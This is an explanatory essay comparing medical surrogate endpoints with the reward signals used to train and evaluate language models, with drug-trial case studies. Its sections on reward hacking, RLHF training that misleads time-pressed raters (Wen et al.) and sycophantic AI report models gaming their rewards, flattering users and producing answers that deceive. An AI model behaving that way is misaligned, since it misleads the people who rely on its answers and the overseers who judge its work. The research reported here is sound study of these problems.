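# Validating combinations of reward signals as surrogates for human judgment

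## Surrogates in medicine and reward signals in AI

A surrogate is a cheap or early measurement that people use in place of the outcome they care about. Drug trials have relied on surrogates for decades. For example, a trial might measure changes in a blood test result over weeks instead of counting heart attacks or deaths that may take years to occur. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, similarly have software score a response instead of asking a person to judge it. Biostatisticians have developed ways to test whether a surrogate predicts the outcome it replaces, and much, but not all, of that work also applies to the scores used in AI.

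### How developers use reward signals

A reward signal is any score that developers use to train a language model or to choose among its responses. The best-known kind comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback. People mark which of two responses to the same prompt they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each response a single number, higher for the kind of response people preferred. The language model then writes responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them much faster than people could, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The standard objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

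An AI judge does a similar job with less preparation. It is a general-purpose language model given written instructions to grade a response or pick the better of two. A rule-based check is even simpler. It is a program that runs the tests for a piece of code, or compares the last line of a math solution with the known answer.

A rubric breaks the judgment into weighted criteria that a model checks one at a time. For a question about a child's fever, it might add five points for naming the signs that call for a doctor, add three for a correct dose, and subtract four for an invented source. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, describe a rubric used at Meta to pick test cases rather than grade responses. An AI judge reads a logged conversation and rates each user turn on a five-point scale for how much the next response could matter. For turns rated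 three or higher, it also records features such as how much the turn depends on earlier context and whether it is make-or-break. The turns are then ranked by the product of these ratings, with extra weight for make-or-break turns.

Developers can use any of these scores without training anything. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n responses to one prompt, a judge or reward model scores them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four responses whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector would pick the first. If a judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74.

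The same scores are also used to compare whole models. In reinforcement learning, the thing being trained is called the policy. Here, a policy is a language model in a particular configuration, so a later checkpoint from the same training run is a new policy, and so is the old model with an edited system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation). Two research communities have separately developed scores for ranking policies and scores for training them. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that the two should work together more closely, and shows that evaluation metrics outperform reward models on some tasks.

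Each kind of signal leaves something out. According to Wang and colleagues, a reward model reduces varied human judgments to one number, and training can then exploit raters' liking for an authoritative tone or a tidy layout. An AI judge has the blind spots of the model behind it. A check on the final answer gives full credit to a lucky guess with made-up reasoning. Developers now commonly use several signals at once, hoping that one covers what another misses. For example, they might use tests to check whether code runs and an AI judge to assess whether the explanation makes sense. Several reward signals used together form a bundle, however they are combined. Even a single rubric is a small bundle, since each criterion has its own score.

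### Surrogates and true outcomes

Cholesterol is a familiar medical example. People with high cholesterol have more heart disease on average, and a trial can show fairly quickly that a pill lowers it. But patients take the pill to avoid heart attacks, so heart attacks are the true outcome and cholesterol is the surrogate. Evidence that simvastatin, a widely used cholesterol drug, lowered cholesterol came before proof that it reduced cardiovascular disease, which arrived about five years after the drug was introduced.

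DeMets, Psaty and Fleming describe true outcomes as direct measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives (*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*). Many influences besides the drug often affect these outcomes, which shrinks the effect a trial can expect to find, so the trial needs more patients and longer follow-up. An extra year can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), partly because the company loses time with exclusive rights to sell the drug. Surrogates make trials shorter and smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* uses "validated" only for surrogates that extensive testing has shown to predict a clinical outcome.

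For a language model, the true outcome is either a stated human judgment, such as a doctor's verdict on whether a medical answer is safe, or a later result that people care about. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses the example of a customer-support assistant. An AI judge scores whether a reply resolves the customer's ticket, but the company wants to know whether the problem stayed solved, with no hand-off to a human and no further contact within seven days.

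The two fields line up like this:

| In a drug trial | In AI training and evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | Response to a prompt |
| Treatment | Change of policy |
| Trial with two arms | Policy comparison: two policies on the same prompts |
| Marker, such as cholesterol | Reward score |
| Survival | Human judgment |

AI has one advantage over medicine here, which is that researchers can give every prompt to both policies and compare the results. A patient usually gets either the drug or the placebo, so nobody learns what the other would have done for that patient.

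### Two levels of agreement

A surrogate can agree with the true outcome in two senses, and people often take evidence of one for evidence of the other.

Individual-level agreement means that patients with a better marker live longer, or that responses with higher scores get better ratings from people. Policy-level agreement, which medicine calls trial-level surrogacy, means that one can predict how much a new policy will raise the average human rating from how much it raises the average score. A single set of responses with both scores and human ratings is enough to test individual-level agreement, but testing policy-level agreement requires many policy comparisons, each with both measurements, just as the medical version requires many trials.

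*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) discusses a breast cancer marker that passes as a surrogate at the patient level but fails at the trial level. The marker is whether the surgeon finds no cancer left in a patient who received drugs before surgery. Patients with no cancer left do much better afterwards. Yet across randomized trials, how much a treatment raised the share of such patients barely predicted how much it delayed relapse or death.

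Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

- Patients at low risk tend to do well on both the marker and survival, whatever the treatment. Prompts behave in the same way: some draw good responses from every policy, and Landesberg finds that judge and reference scores agree largely because both track such differences between prompts.
- A treatment can affect survival by a route that bypasses the marker, such as a toxic side effect. A new policy might write clearer explanations, which the judge rewards, and also invent more facts, which it misses.
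- Doctors who see a poor marker may switch to stronger therapy, and this blurs the link between the original treatment and survival. The nearest case in AI is probably a product that discards low-scoring responses and generates new ones before the user sees anything.

A developer who wants to know whether a new policy is better needs policy-level agreement. Individual-level agreement matters more for best-of-n selection, which picks the best response to one prompt. For that use, the agreement has to hold among responses to the same prompt, and agreement measured across many prompts does not establish that it does.

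### Where the correspondence is weak

Cholesterol contributes to heart disease, so a drug that lowers it acts on a cause. Buyse and colleagues describe the ideal marker as one that lies on the causal path from treatment to outcome. A judge's score does not lie on such a path. The judge and a person each score the same response, and neither score affects the other. Because the scores are two measurements of one object, measurement error is a much bigger part of the problem. Schultzberg shows that a judge with the same accuracy on both policies only shrinks the measured difference between them. If its accuracy differs between the policies, it can make a real gain look like a loss, and scoring more prompts only makes the wrong answer more precise. Buyse and colleagues point out, however, that a surrogate doesn't have to cause the outcome to be useful for prediction, as long as effects on the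 surrogate closely track effects on survival across many trials.

A more serious difference is that training changes a policy over thousands of rounds in whichever direction raises its score. Medicine has some of this pressure, since drug companies choose compounds partly because they move a marker, but nothing in a patient's body changes in this way to improve a test result. According to Wang and colleagues, high scores usually go with real quality early in training, but further training pushes the policy toward kinds of responses that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where the score depends on surface features. A developer who measures good agreement with human judgment before training therefore cannot assume that it will last through training.

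The supply of evidence also differs, this time in AI's favor. The breast cancer analysis above used 12 trials with 11,955 patients, and another that Buyse and colleagues report used 8 trials with 21,480. Statisticians cannot order more trials, but a developer can produce a new policy by saving a checkpoint or editing a prompt, and can collect ratings on it within days. Li and colleagues assembled 489 policy comparisons from 27 experiments on one deployed assistant. These provide somewhat less evidence than 489 independent comparisons would, because comparisons within an experiment can share a control policy. Developers can gather evidence this easily only when the true outcome is easy to measure. At Meta, each measurement of user engagement takes seven days and uses scarce traffic, which is why the company wanted a surrogate.

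The top row of the table, which matches patients to responses, also holds only for some outcomes. If the true outcome is a person's rating of a response, the judge and the person score the same thing. If it is a later result, such as whether a user comes back, Schultzberg notes that the judge scores responses while the company measures people, and there may be no unit for which anyone observes both the score and the outcome. Individual-level agreement is then hard even to define, but policy-level agreement still makes sense.

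### From biostatistics to AI evaluation

The idea of treating AI scores explicitly as surrogates is about a year old. In December 2025, Eddie Landesberg and Manjari Narayan proposed causal judge evaluation, which fits a rule that converts a judge's cheap scores into predicted values of an expensive label, then checks on a small labeled sample from each new policy whether the rule still holds. They used one judge's scores, with response length as an optional extra input. Landesberg's best-of-n study followed in March 2026 and mentions surrogate theory mainly as a way to interpret its results.

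*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, June 2026) applies the theory to A/B tests, which show two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compare what they do. Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, asked when a language model could take the users' place. Spotify's summary, *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, explains that a surrogate will give the right answer if it captures everything about a treatment that matters for the outcome. The surrogate here is a model's imitation of human behavior, not a grade for a response, so the results apply to reward signals only by analogy. As with reward signals, though, the experimenter generates the surrogate, and can draw it many times for the same case and average the draws.

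Schultzberg's own paper of October 2026 comes closest to the policy-level question, since it examines whether gains on an automatic evaluation predict gains with real users across many product changes. A month later, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) set out a staged check for an AI judge whose probabilities serve directly as the training reward. The judge is compared with human-labeled responses before training, and people audit responses from the last 50 training steps. The paper covers only a single judge.

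A search in December 2026 found no study that validates a bundle of reward signals as a whole. Schultzberg says in one sentence that his framework extends to several graders through a surrogate index, a method that Susan Athey and colleagues published in 2019 for combining several short-term measures into one prediction of a long-term result, but he does not develop the idea. Li and colleagues test a weighted sum of four features against randomized experiments. But the sum combines one learned score with descriptive data, such as whether the new model belongs to a higher capability tier than the old one, and they use it to rank candidates, not as a training objective. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) examines what a score of a process adds once the final status and the cost are known. Anyone building a bundle faces the same question, but the paper considers only one added score.

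The procedure in the following sections therefore draws on biostatistics for tests of agreement and experience with composite outcomes, and on machine learning for evidence on how judges err and how training affects a score.

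## Drugs that improved several markers and failed patients

In the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs solely because the drugs suppressed the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice. It enrolled only patients whose extra beats had already declined on one of the drugs, then randomly assigned each patient to that drug or a placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

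CAST is the classic case of a single marker misleading doctors. Measuring several things, as a developer does with a bundle of reward signals, doesn't always prevent this. Torcetrapib, venetoclax and obeticholic acid each improved at least two markers associated with better health, but in the trials that counted deaths, none of the drugs reduced them.

### Torcetrapib

Torcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol and lowers LDL cholesterol by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles (the "good" kind) and into LDL particles, which build up in artery walls. According to *Unravelling HDL*, several population studies had linked gene variants that weaken CETP to higher HDL, lower LDL and less cardiovascular disease.

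Pfizer's ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 people with a history of cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. All took a statin, and half also took torcetrapib. *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors* reports that HDL cholesterol rose by 72% on the drug, from 49 to 83 mg/dL. LDL cholesterol fell by nearly 25% compared with placebo. But patients taking torcetrapib had cardiovascular events at 1.25 times the rate of those not taking it (a hazard ratio of 1.25). The trial ended early, in December 2006, after a median of 550 days. By then torcetrapib had added 1.2 percentage points to the share of patients with a cardiovascular event and 0.4 points to the share who died, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*.

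The usual explanation is a side effect unrelated to cholesterol. *Beyond Body Weight* attributes the deaths to a rise in aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt, along with higher blood pressure and shifts in blood electrolytes. Blood pressure is easy to measure, and it rose in an imaging trial of 900 patients described in *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events*. Torcetrapib raised HDL by 52% and lowered LDL by 21% in that trial, but it also raised systolic blood pressure by 2.8 mm Hg and did not visibly improve the arteries.

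*High-Density Lipoprotein* argues against this explanation. It calculates that the side effect would have had to raise mortality by about 125% to cancel the benefit doctors expected from the cholesterol improvements. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from adding percentages that cannot be added. The review's better argument is that dalcetrapib, another CETP blocker, did not raise blood pressure and still did not reduce cardiovascular deaths. Dalcetrapib mainly raises HDL, so its failure suggests that raising HDL this way does little for patients. Torcetrapib probably failed both because its effect on HDL had almost no value and because it caused harm that did not show up in either cholesterol marker.

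Niacin had a similar history, without the clear increase in deaths. In two large trials, adding it to statins raised HDL and lowered both LDL and triglycerides, another blood fat, but *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* reports no reduction in deaths.

Torcetrapib improved both HDL and LDL by acting on a single protein, so the two improvements were not independent evidence for the drug. The same can happen with a combination of reward signals. If a policy starts writing longer, more orderly answers, that one change may raise a reward model's score, an AI judge's grade and the score on a rubric item for completeness.

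### Venetoclax in myeloma

Multiple myeloma is a cancer of the blood cells that make antibodies. The BELLINI trial enrolled 291 patients whose myeloma had returned or persisted after one to three earlier treatments. All received two standard drugs. Two thirds were randomly assigned to also receive venetoclax, which blocks a protein that keeps cancer cells alive, and the rest received a placebo.

Venetoclax did better than placebo on measures of the cancer itself. More patients responded to treatment, and a test able to detect one cancer cell in 100,000 found none in 13% of patients on venetoclax and 1% on placebo, according to *Review of Venetoclax in CLL, AML and Multiple Myeloma*. Median progression-free survival, the time until the cancer advances or the patient dies, was 23.2 months on venetoclax and 11.4 months on placebo. But after a median follow-up of 28.6 months, 64 patients on venetoclax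 (33%) had died, compared with 24 (25%) on placebo. *Recent Advances in the Treatment of Patients with Multiple Myeloma* gives a hazard ratio for death of 1.46.

Progression-free survival counts deaths, which makes this result more surprising. But it records only the first event, whether progression or death. Venetoclax delayed so many progressions that a smaller number of extra deaths hardly affected the total, and deaths after progression were not counted. In an early analysis, 14 patients had died during or soon after treatment with venetoclax, compared with one on placebo. *Novel Non-Immunologic Agents for Relapsed and Refractory Multiple Myeloma* attributes most of these deaths to infection or advancing cancer, although serious infections were about equally common in the two groups. A combined measure can therefore favor the worse treatment even when the true outcome is one of its components.

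The average also hid a difference between patients. Thirty-five of the 291 had a chromosome change called t(11;14), which makes myeloma cells depend more on the protein that venetoclax blocks. After about four years of follow-up, their median progression-free survival was 36.8 months on venetoclax and 9.3 months on placebo. *Exploring the current molecular landscape and management of multiple myeloma patients* reports a hazard ratio for death of 0.61 in this group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 2.32, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or serious harm. The excess deaths occurred mainly in patients without the chromosome change whose cells made little of the target protein. A developer would face the same problem if a new policy did better on coding prompts and worse on medical ones, while the bundle showed only an average gain.

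Specialists have not abandoned these markers. In April 2024, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) voted unanimously to accept residual disease as a basis for early approval of myeloma drugs. Simon, Al-Sawaf and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate endpoints in mature B-cell neoplasms*, call this a sign of trust in the marker. They note that the vote rested on about as much data as exists for chronic lymphocytic leukemia, a related cancer, where effects on residual disease have a modest correlation of 0.71 with effects on survival. The vote is compatible with the BELLINI result, because a marker can predict well across most trials and still fail for one drug. That possibility also makes it risky to rely on the marker for a new drug.

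### Obeticholic acid

Obeticholic acid is the closest of the three to a combination of reward signals, because regulators approved it on a rule that combined markers. It treats primary biliary cholangitis, a rare disease in which the immune system slowly destroys the liver's small bile ducts. Some patients need a transplant or die, but usually only after many years. Doctors track the disease with blood tests for two markers: alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that rises when bile cannot drain, and bilirubin, a pigment that a failing liver does not clear.

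In POISE, the trial behind the approval, a patient counted as a responder only if alkaline phosphatase fell by at least 15%, it ended up below 1.67 times the upper limit of normal, and bilirubin was within the normal range. *Optimizing Care in Primary Biliary Cholangitis* reports that 46% to 47% of patients on the drug met all three conditions, compared with 10% on placebo.

Two more liver enzymes also fell, according to *Greater Transplant-Free Survival in Patients Receiving Obeticholic Acid for Primary Biliary Cholangitis*. *Reduction and stabilization of bilirubin with obeticholic acid treatment* reports that among the quarter of patients with the highest direct bilirubin (one form of the pigment) at the start, total bilirubin rose by 4.4 µmol/L on placebo and fell by 4.5 to 5.1 µmol/L on the drug. The drug also improved the GLOBE and UK-PBC scores, two formulas that combine several test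 results to predict survival without a transplant. *The Personalized Management of Primary Biliary Cholangitis* describes this improvement as part of the initial enthusiasm for the drug. Both formulas predicted a benefit, and researchers had fitted them to patients' outcomes, so they correspond to a bundle of reward signals whose weights come from data on the true outcome.

The FDA granted the drug accelerated approval in May 2016. This route allows approval of a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, provided the company then runs a trial to confirm that benefit. The confirmatory trial, COBALT, assigned 334 patients to the drug or a placebo and counted deaths, transplants and several signs of liver failure. *COBALT* (Kowdley, Hirschfield and colleagues, 2024) reports that 48 of 168 patients on the drug and 48 of 166 on placebo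 had such an event. The hazard ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.51).

The FDA's presentation gives a more favorable figure of 0.84, with an interval from 0.61 to 1.16. It uses a wider list of events, which the agency had agreed to in December 2021 after new safety restrictions ruled out 55% of the enrolled patients. The additions included some laboratory findings, such as a bilirubin level above 3 mg/dL, so the outcome now included part of the surrogate it was meant to check. In *FDA Introductory Remarks*, Mehta (2024) and her FDA colleagues attribute the apparent trend toward efficacy largely to biomarkers.

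But deaths and transplants, the events least open to interpretation, were more common on the drug than on placebo. Among patients still eligible for treatment under the drug's label, 7 of 81 on the drug needed a transplant and 4 died. On placebo, 1 of 68 needed a transplant and 1 died. FDA's *Serious liver injury being observed in patients without cirrhosis taking Ocaliva* (2024) gives a hazard ratio of 4.77, with an interval from 1.03 to 22.09. The evidence is thin because there were only 13 events, and one of the four deaths on the drug was from lymphoma and another from bleeding around the brain. On the other hand, the one placebo patient who needed a transplant had switched to the commercial drug and taken it for two years.

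Intercept, the manufacturer, funded the COBALT paper and employed several of its authors. In it, Kowdley and colleagues argue that routine testing of the marker, alkaline phosphatase, undermined the trial. Patients on placebo could see that their level was still high and leave for the commercial product. About 16% of the placebo group started it, compared with 8% of the drug group. Buyse and colleagues consider this kind of marker-driven switching the most important reason that surrogates mislead. Statistical corrections for the switching lowered the hazard ratio to 0.77, but the interval still included 1. A comparison with 1,051 untreated patients from insurance records gave a much more favorable ratio of 0.39.

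There is reason to doubt that last figure, because the comparison stopped counting events 90 days after a patient quit the drug. In the randomized trial, 48 patients assigned to the drug had an event, and 31 of them had already quit, typically nine months earlier. If the drug injured some patients' livers and they then stopped taking it, the comparison would have left out many of the relevant events. Mehta's colleagues also point out that switching can hide a harm as well as a benefit.

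Regulators sided with the randomized result. The European Medicines Agency recommended revoking the approval in June 2024, and the European Union did so. Its committee did not think the observational data could outweigh COBALT, as Fiorucci, Urbani and colleagues explain in *Obeticholic Acid and Other Farnesoid-X-Receptor (FXR) Agonists* (2025). FDA advisers voted 13 to 1 that the evidence did not verify a benefit, and the FDA refused full approval that November (HCPLive, 2024). In September 2025 the FDA asked Intercept to withdraw the drug (Fierce Pharma, *Intercept, after many setbacks, pulls liver disease drug Ocaliva in US*). The company took it off the US market on November 14, nine and a half years after approval (Intercept Pharmaceuticals, 2025). The drug is still approved in the UK.

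COBALT was an imperfect test of the combined marker. Its patients were sicker than those in POISE, and only 10% of the drug group met the biochemical target after a year, against 2% on placebo. A larger improvement in the markers might have produced some benefit, but people had already taken the drug for years on the assumption that improving the markers would help them.

### How often surrogates hold up

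All three cases are hand-picked failures, so they cannot show how common failure is. Accelerated approvals give a rough count. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, examined 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had approved this way between 2012 and 2020. By November 2024 the position was:

| Evidence that patients live longer | Number of uses | Share |
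|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27 | 30% |
| No | 30 | 33% |
| Still unknown | 33 | 37% |

Just under half of the 57 drug uses with an answer about survival had lengthened life. Naci and colleagues estimate that three uses accounted for 68% of all the years of life that early access gave to patients on Medicare, the US insurance program for older people. Four uses appear to have shortened lives.

Conversion to regular approval is weaker evidence than it sounds. The FDA converted 51 of the 90, but only 25 of those had shown longer survival. The other 26 conversions were again based on surrogates. An AI developer does something similar when it checks one AI judge against another and calls the first one validated.

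In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined 166 cancer approvals between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, and 30 were off the market. Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions, 34 showed longer survival. Only 35 of the 102 trials had results on quality of life, and 14 of those 35 showed an improvement. Some drugs without a survival gain therefore did help patients. Others may lengthen life even though a trial cannot show it, for example because patients in the comparison group take the same drug later.

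These shares describe surrogates that experts found plausible before anyone had shown that effects on the surrogate predict effects on survival. Such surrogates turned out to be right about half the time. Most reward signals today are also plausible but unproven, though these shares are not the odds that a given one works.

Some surrogates have done much better. Buyse and colleagues list disease-free survival after colon cancer surgery among the successes. It measures how long a patient lives without the cancer returning. In 2005, Daniel Sargent and colleagues tested it on individual records of 20,898 patients from 18 randomized trials and found a correlation of 0.92 between a treatment's effect on disease-free survival and its effect on overall survival. Disease-free survival is close to overall survival in this case because most patients whose colon cancer returned in those years died of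 it fairly soon.

A good surrogate can become less reliable over time. In 10 trials in advanced colorectal cancer, from the period when doctors had only one family of drugs to offer after progression, treatment effects on progression-free survival accounted for 98% of the variation in effects on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the figure was 46%, although the definition of progression-free survival had not changed. Buyse and colleagues link the drop to the growing number of effective treatments that patients could receive after their cancer progressed.

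### Why markers fail

In 1996, Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described the main reasons surrogate endpoints fail, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* They drew four causal patterns, each with a counterpart in reward signals.

- **The marker is off the causal path.** It accompanies the disease without contributing to it, so a drug can change it and do nothing for the patient. HDL cholesterol may be such a marker. A tidy layout plays the same part in a policy's answers.
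- **The disease has other paths.** The drug acts only on the one that the marker tracks, and patients gain less than the marker suggests. A coding policy that trains against a set of tests may fix the bugs they cover and leave security holes elsewhere.
- **The drug works by a path that the marker misses.** Interferon gamma prevented serious infections in people with a rare immune disorder, although the laboratory measure that researchers expected it to improve barely changed. A policy that learns to ask a useful clarifying question could likewise lose points with a judge that expects an immediate answer.
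- **The drug does something else as well.** Encainide and flecainide could themselves set off fatal heart rhythms, and torcetrapib raised blood pressure. The counterpart is the policy described earlier that writes more clearly but invents more facts.

Adding markers can help when a disease affects patients through several pathways, provided that each new marker covers a pathway the others miss. Extra markers reveal a side effect only if one of them measures it. More measurements of blood fats would not have revealed torcetrapib's problem, but blood pressure readings revealed part of it.

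### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves a marker and a better marker is associated with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes outcomes worse. A made-up trial with 1,000 patients in each group shows how all three can be true at once.

| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a normal marker | 400 | 700 |
| Deaths among them | 40 (10%) | 126 (18%) |
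| Patients with an abnormal marker | 600 | 300 |
| Deaths among them | 180 (30%) | 114 (38%) |
| All deaths | 220 | 240 |

Without the drug, 10% of patients with a normal marker die, as do 30% of those with an abnormal one. Among 1,000 patients, the drug gives 300 more a normal marker, which prevents 300 × 0.20 = 60 deaths. But its side effect kills 8% of patients, whatever their marker, which causes 80 deaths, so 20 more patients die overall. In general, the change in the risk of death is the harm from the side effect minus the benefit through the marker, here 0.08 − 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.02. This drug does more harm than good if its side effect kills more than 6% of patients.

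Within each group, the marker appears to predict death very well. On both the drug and placebo, the death rate is 20 percentage points lower among patients with a normal reading than among the others. The problem appears only when the two groups are compared. Among patients with a normal reading, 18% die on the drug and 10% die on placebo.

Now suppose that the marker in the table stands for whether the disease is under control, and that doctors have to infer this from imperfect tests. Each test is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A single test shows control in 44% of the placebo group and 62% of the drug group, a gain of 18 percentage points. A majority vote of three tests is right about 90% of the time, and the gain grows to about 24 points. More tests would bring it closer to the true 30 and make the case for the drug look stronger, but 240 patients would still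 die. Even with independent errors, the tests fail together because none of them measures the side effect.

The same numbers can describe a language model tested on 1,000 medical prompts, with prompts in place of patients and answers a doctor would call unsafe in place of deaths. Three AI judges from different developers grade how clear and complete each answer is. The new policy explains better, but it also gives a made-up dose in an extra 8% of its answers. All three judges prefer it, each by 18 points, even though it gives more unsafe answers than the old policy.

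A rough check of doses against a drug database would help more here than a fourth judge of clarity. Even if it caught only half of the made-up doses, the pass rate on that check would fall by 4 points, giving the developer a reason to investigate. The developer would have to look at the check separately, because averaging it equally with the three judges still puts the new policy 12.5 points ahead.

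## Choosing the outcome the signals must predict

In the medical example above, three judges of clarity preferred the new policy, while a doctor counting unsafe answers would have preferred the old one. They were answering different questions, and a developer has to decide which question matters before testing whether any signal predicts the answer. "Human judgment" is too vague because it doesn't specify whose judgment counts, when the person makes it, with what help, on which prompts, or how the developer combines many judgments into one number.

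### Writing the outcome down first

In clinical trials, an estimand is a precise description of the treatment effect that the trial sets out to measure. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) lists its parts, which include the treatments, the patients, the variable recorded for each patient and the number that summarizes it across patients. Planners also decide how to handle events after treatment starts that change what a measurement means, such as a patient switching drugs. They define the estimand before the trial so that the available data and the method of analysis do not determine the question.

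Most of these parts carry over easily to a policy comparison, but it is easy to forget later events, such as users abandoning a conversation, asking another chatbot or seeing a doctor before anyone follows up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. The researchers counted their use as zero, then repeated the analysis without them. The other 743 people never answered the second survey, so their missing data called for a statistical correction instead.

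A product that asks for a star rating faces the same choice, because the average rating covers only the users who stayed long enough to rate it. The FDA guidance warns against a similar mistake in trials of life-saving drugs, where an average among survivors leaves out the patients who died. One remedy is to count it as a failure when a user gives up.

Writing the outcome down first also prevents a developer from later choosing whichever outcome the signal happens to predict. Three kinds of rater, three points in time and three summaries make 27 possible outcomes. If a worthless signal has a 5% chance of passing each outcome's test, and the tests are independent, it has a 75% chance of passing at least one. Real outcomes overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

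### Whose judgment

A user knows whether an answer fits their situation but usually can't tell whether a dose it recommends is correct. A physician can check the dose but may misjudge what a frightened parent will understand. Paid raters are easier to recruit than physicians but may lack both kinds of knowledge.

Users' approval can be a surrogate for what happens to them later. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with flattering AI in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 people in the US each recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed what they had done or did not. Those who got the endorsement rated the responses about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would return. They also felt about 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize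 or otherwise repair the relationship. In two experiments with written scenarios and 1,605 participants, endorsement reduced willingness to repair the relationship by 21% to 28%. Training on these quality ratings would push a policy toward flattery.

The experiments measured intentions within minutes and did not track what later happened to anyone's relationships. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to back down. The written scenarios are stronger on this point because an online community had already judged the person to be in the wrong. The experiments also compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism.

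### How much time and help

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguished three quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves it, and the training reward, an inexpensive proxy for that approval. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run on their own tests.

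After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. Raters also became worse at spotting errors. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that raters approved rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, the share rose from 30% to 48%.

The reward for programs was whether the code passed the two easiest tests. It correlated at 0.59 with raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two raters. Actual correctness correlated at only 0.49 with the same verdicts. A developer who treated the raters' approval as the true outcome would have found this reward almost as good as a second human rater.

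Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since cast doubt on the study's account of training. They found, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. As a result, the model usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward models received none of the passage. They retested one of the two question-answering setups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, and this time accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the part with human raters. The original team replied that cutting text is common in practice, and that people short of time can't check long articles either.

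The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. It is better evidence about raters, because people with three minutes and access to the passage approved most of those wrong answers, whatever caused the model to write them. The programming result also holds up better. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

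More time and better tools can make a rater's verdict more accurate, but they can also change what a study measures. *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which people worked on health questions whose correct answers came from Cochrane Reviews, systematic summaries of medical evidence. One group had an AI overview of search results. Another had the overview and a chatbot that helped them assess sources without answering the question. A trial like this can score people's conclusions, which matter more for health than their opinions of the assistant. However, if the raters get AI help, the AI's mistakes can enter the reference labels, and a judge built on the same model will then seem more accurate than it is.

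Raters should not know where a response came from. In one of the scenario experiments, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a response came from a person and others that the same response came from an AI. Those told that a person wrote it rated its quality 0.64 points higher on a seven-point scale. The label did not significantly change how far the response swayed them.

### When the person judges

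People's opinions of a model can change as they use it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to control how strongly its responses encouraged a relationship with the user. After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding versions, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to 4 points. After the month, the relationship-seeking versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health, but people who had used them were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

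The wording of the question also mattered. On the first day, participants found one kind of model much more engaging than the other, but they found the two about equally helpful throughout the month.

An answer can also be safe and persuasive without doing much good. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025) randomly assigned 2,302 UK residents to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a health, career or relationship problem, or about hobbies as a control. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

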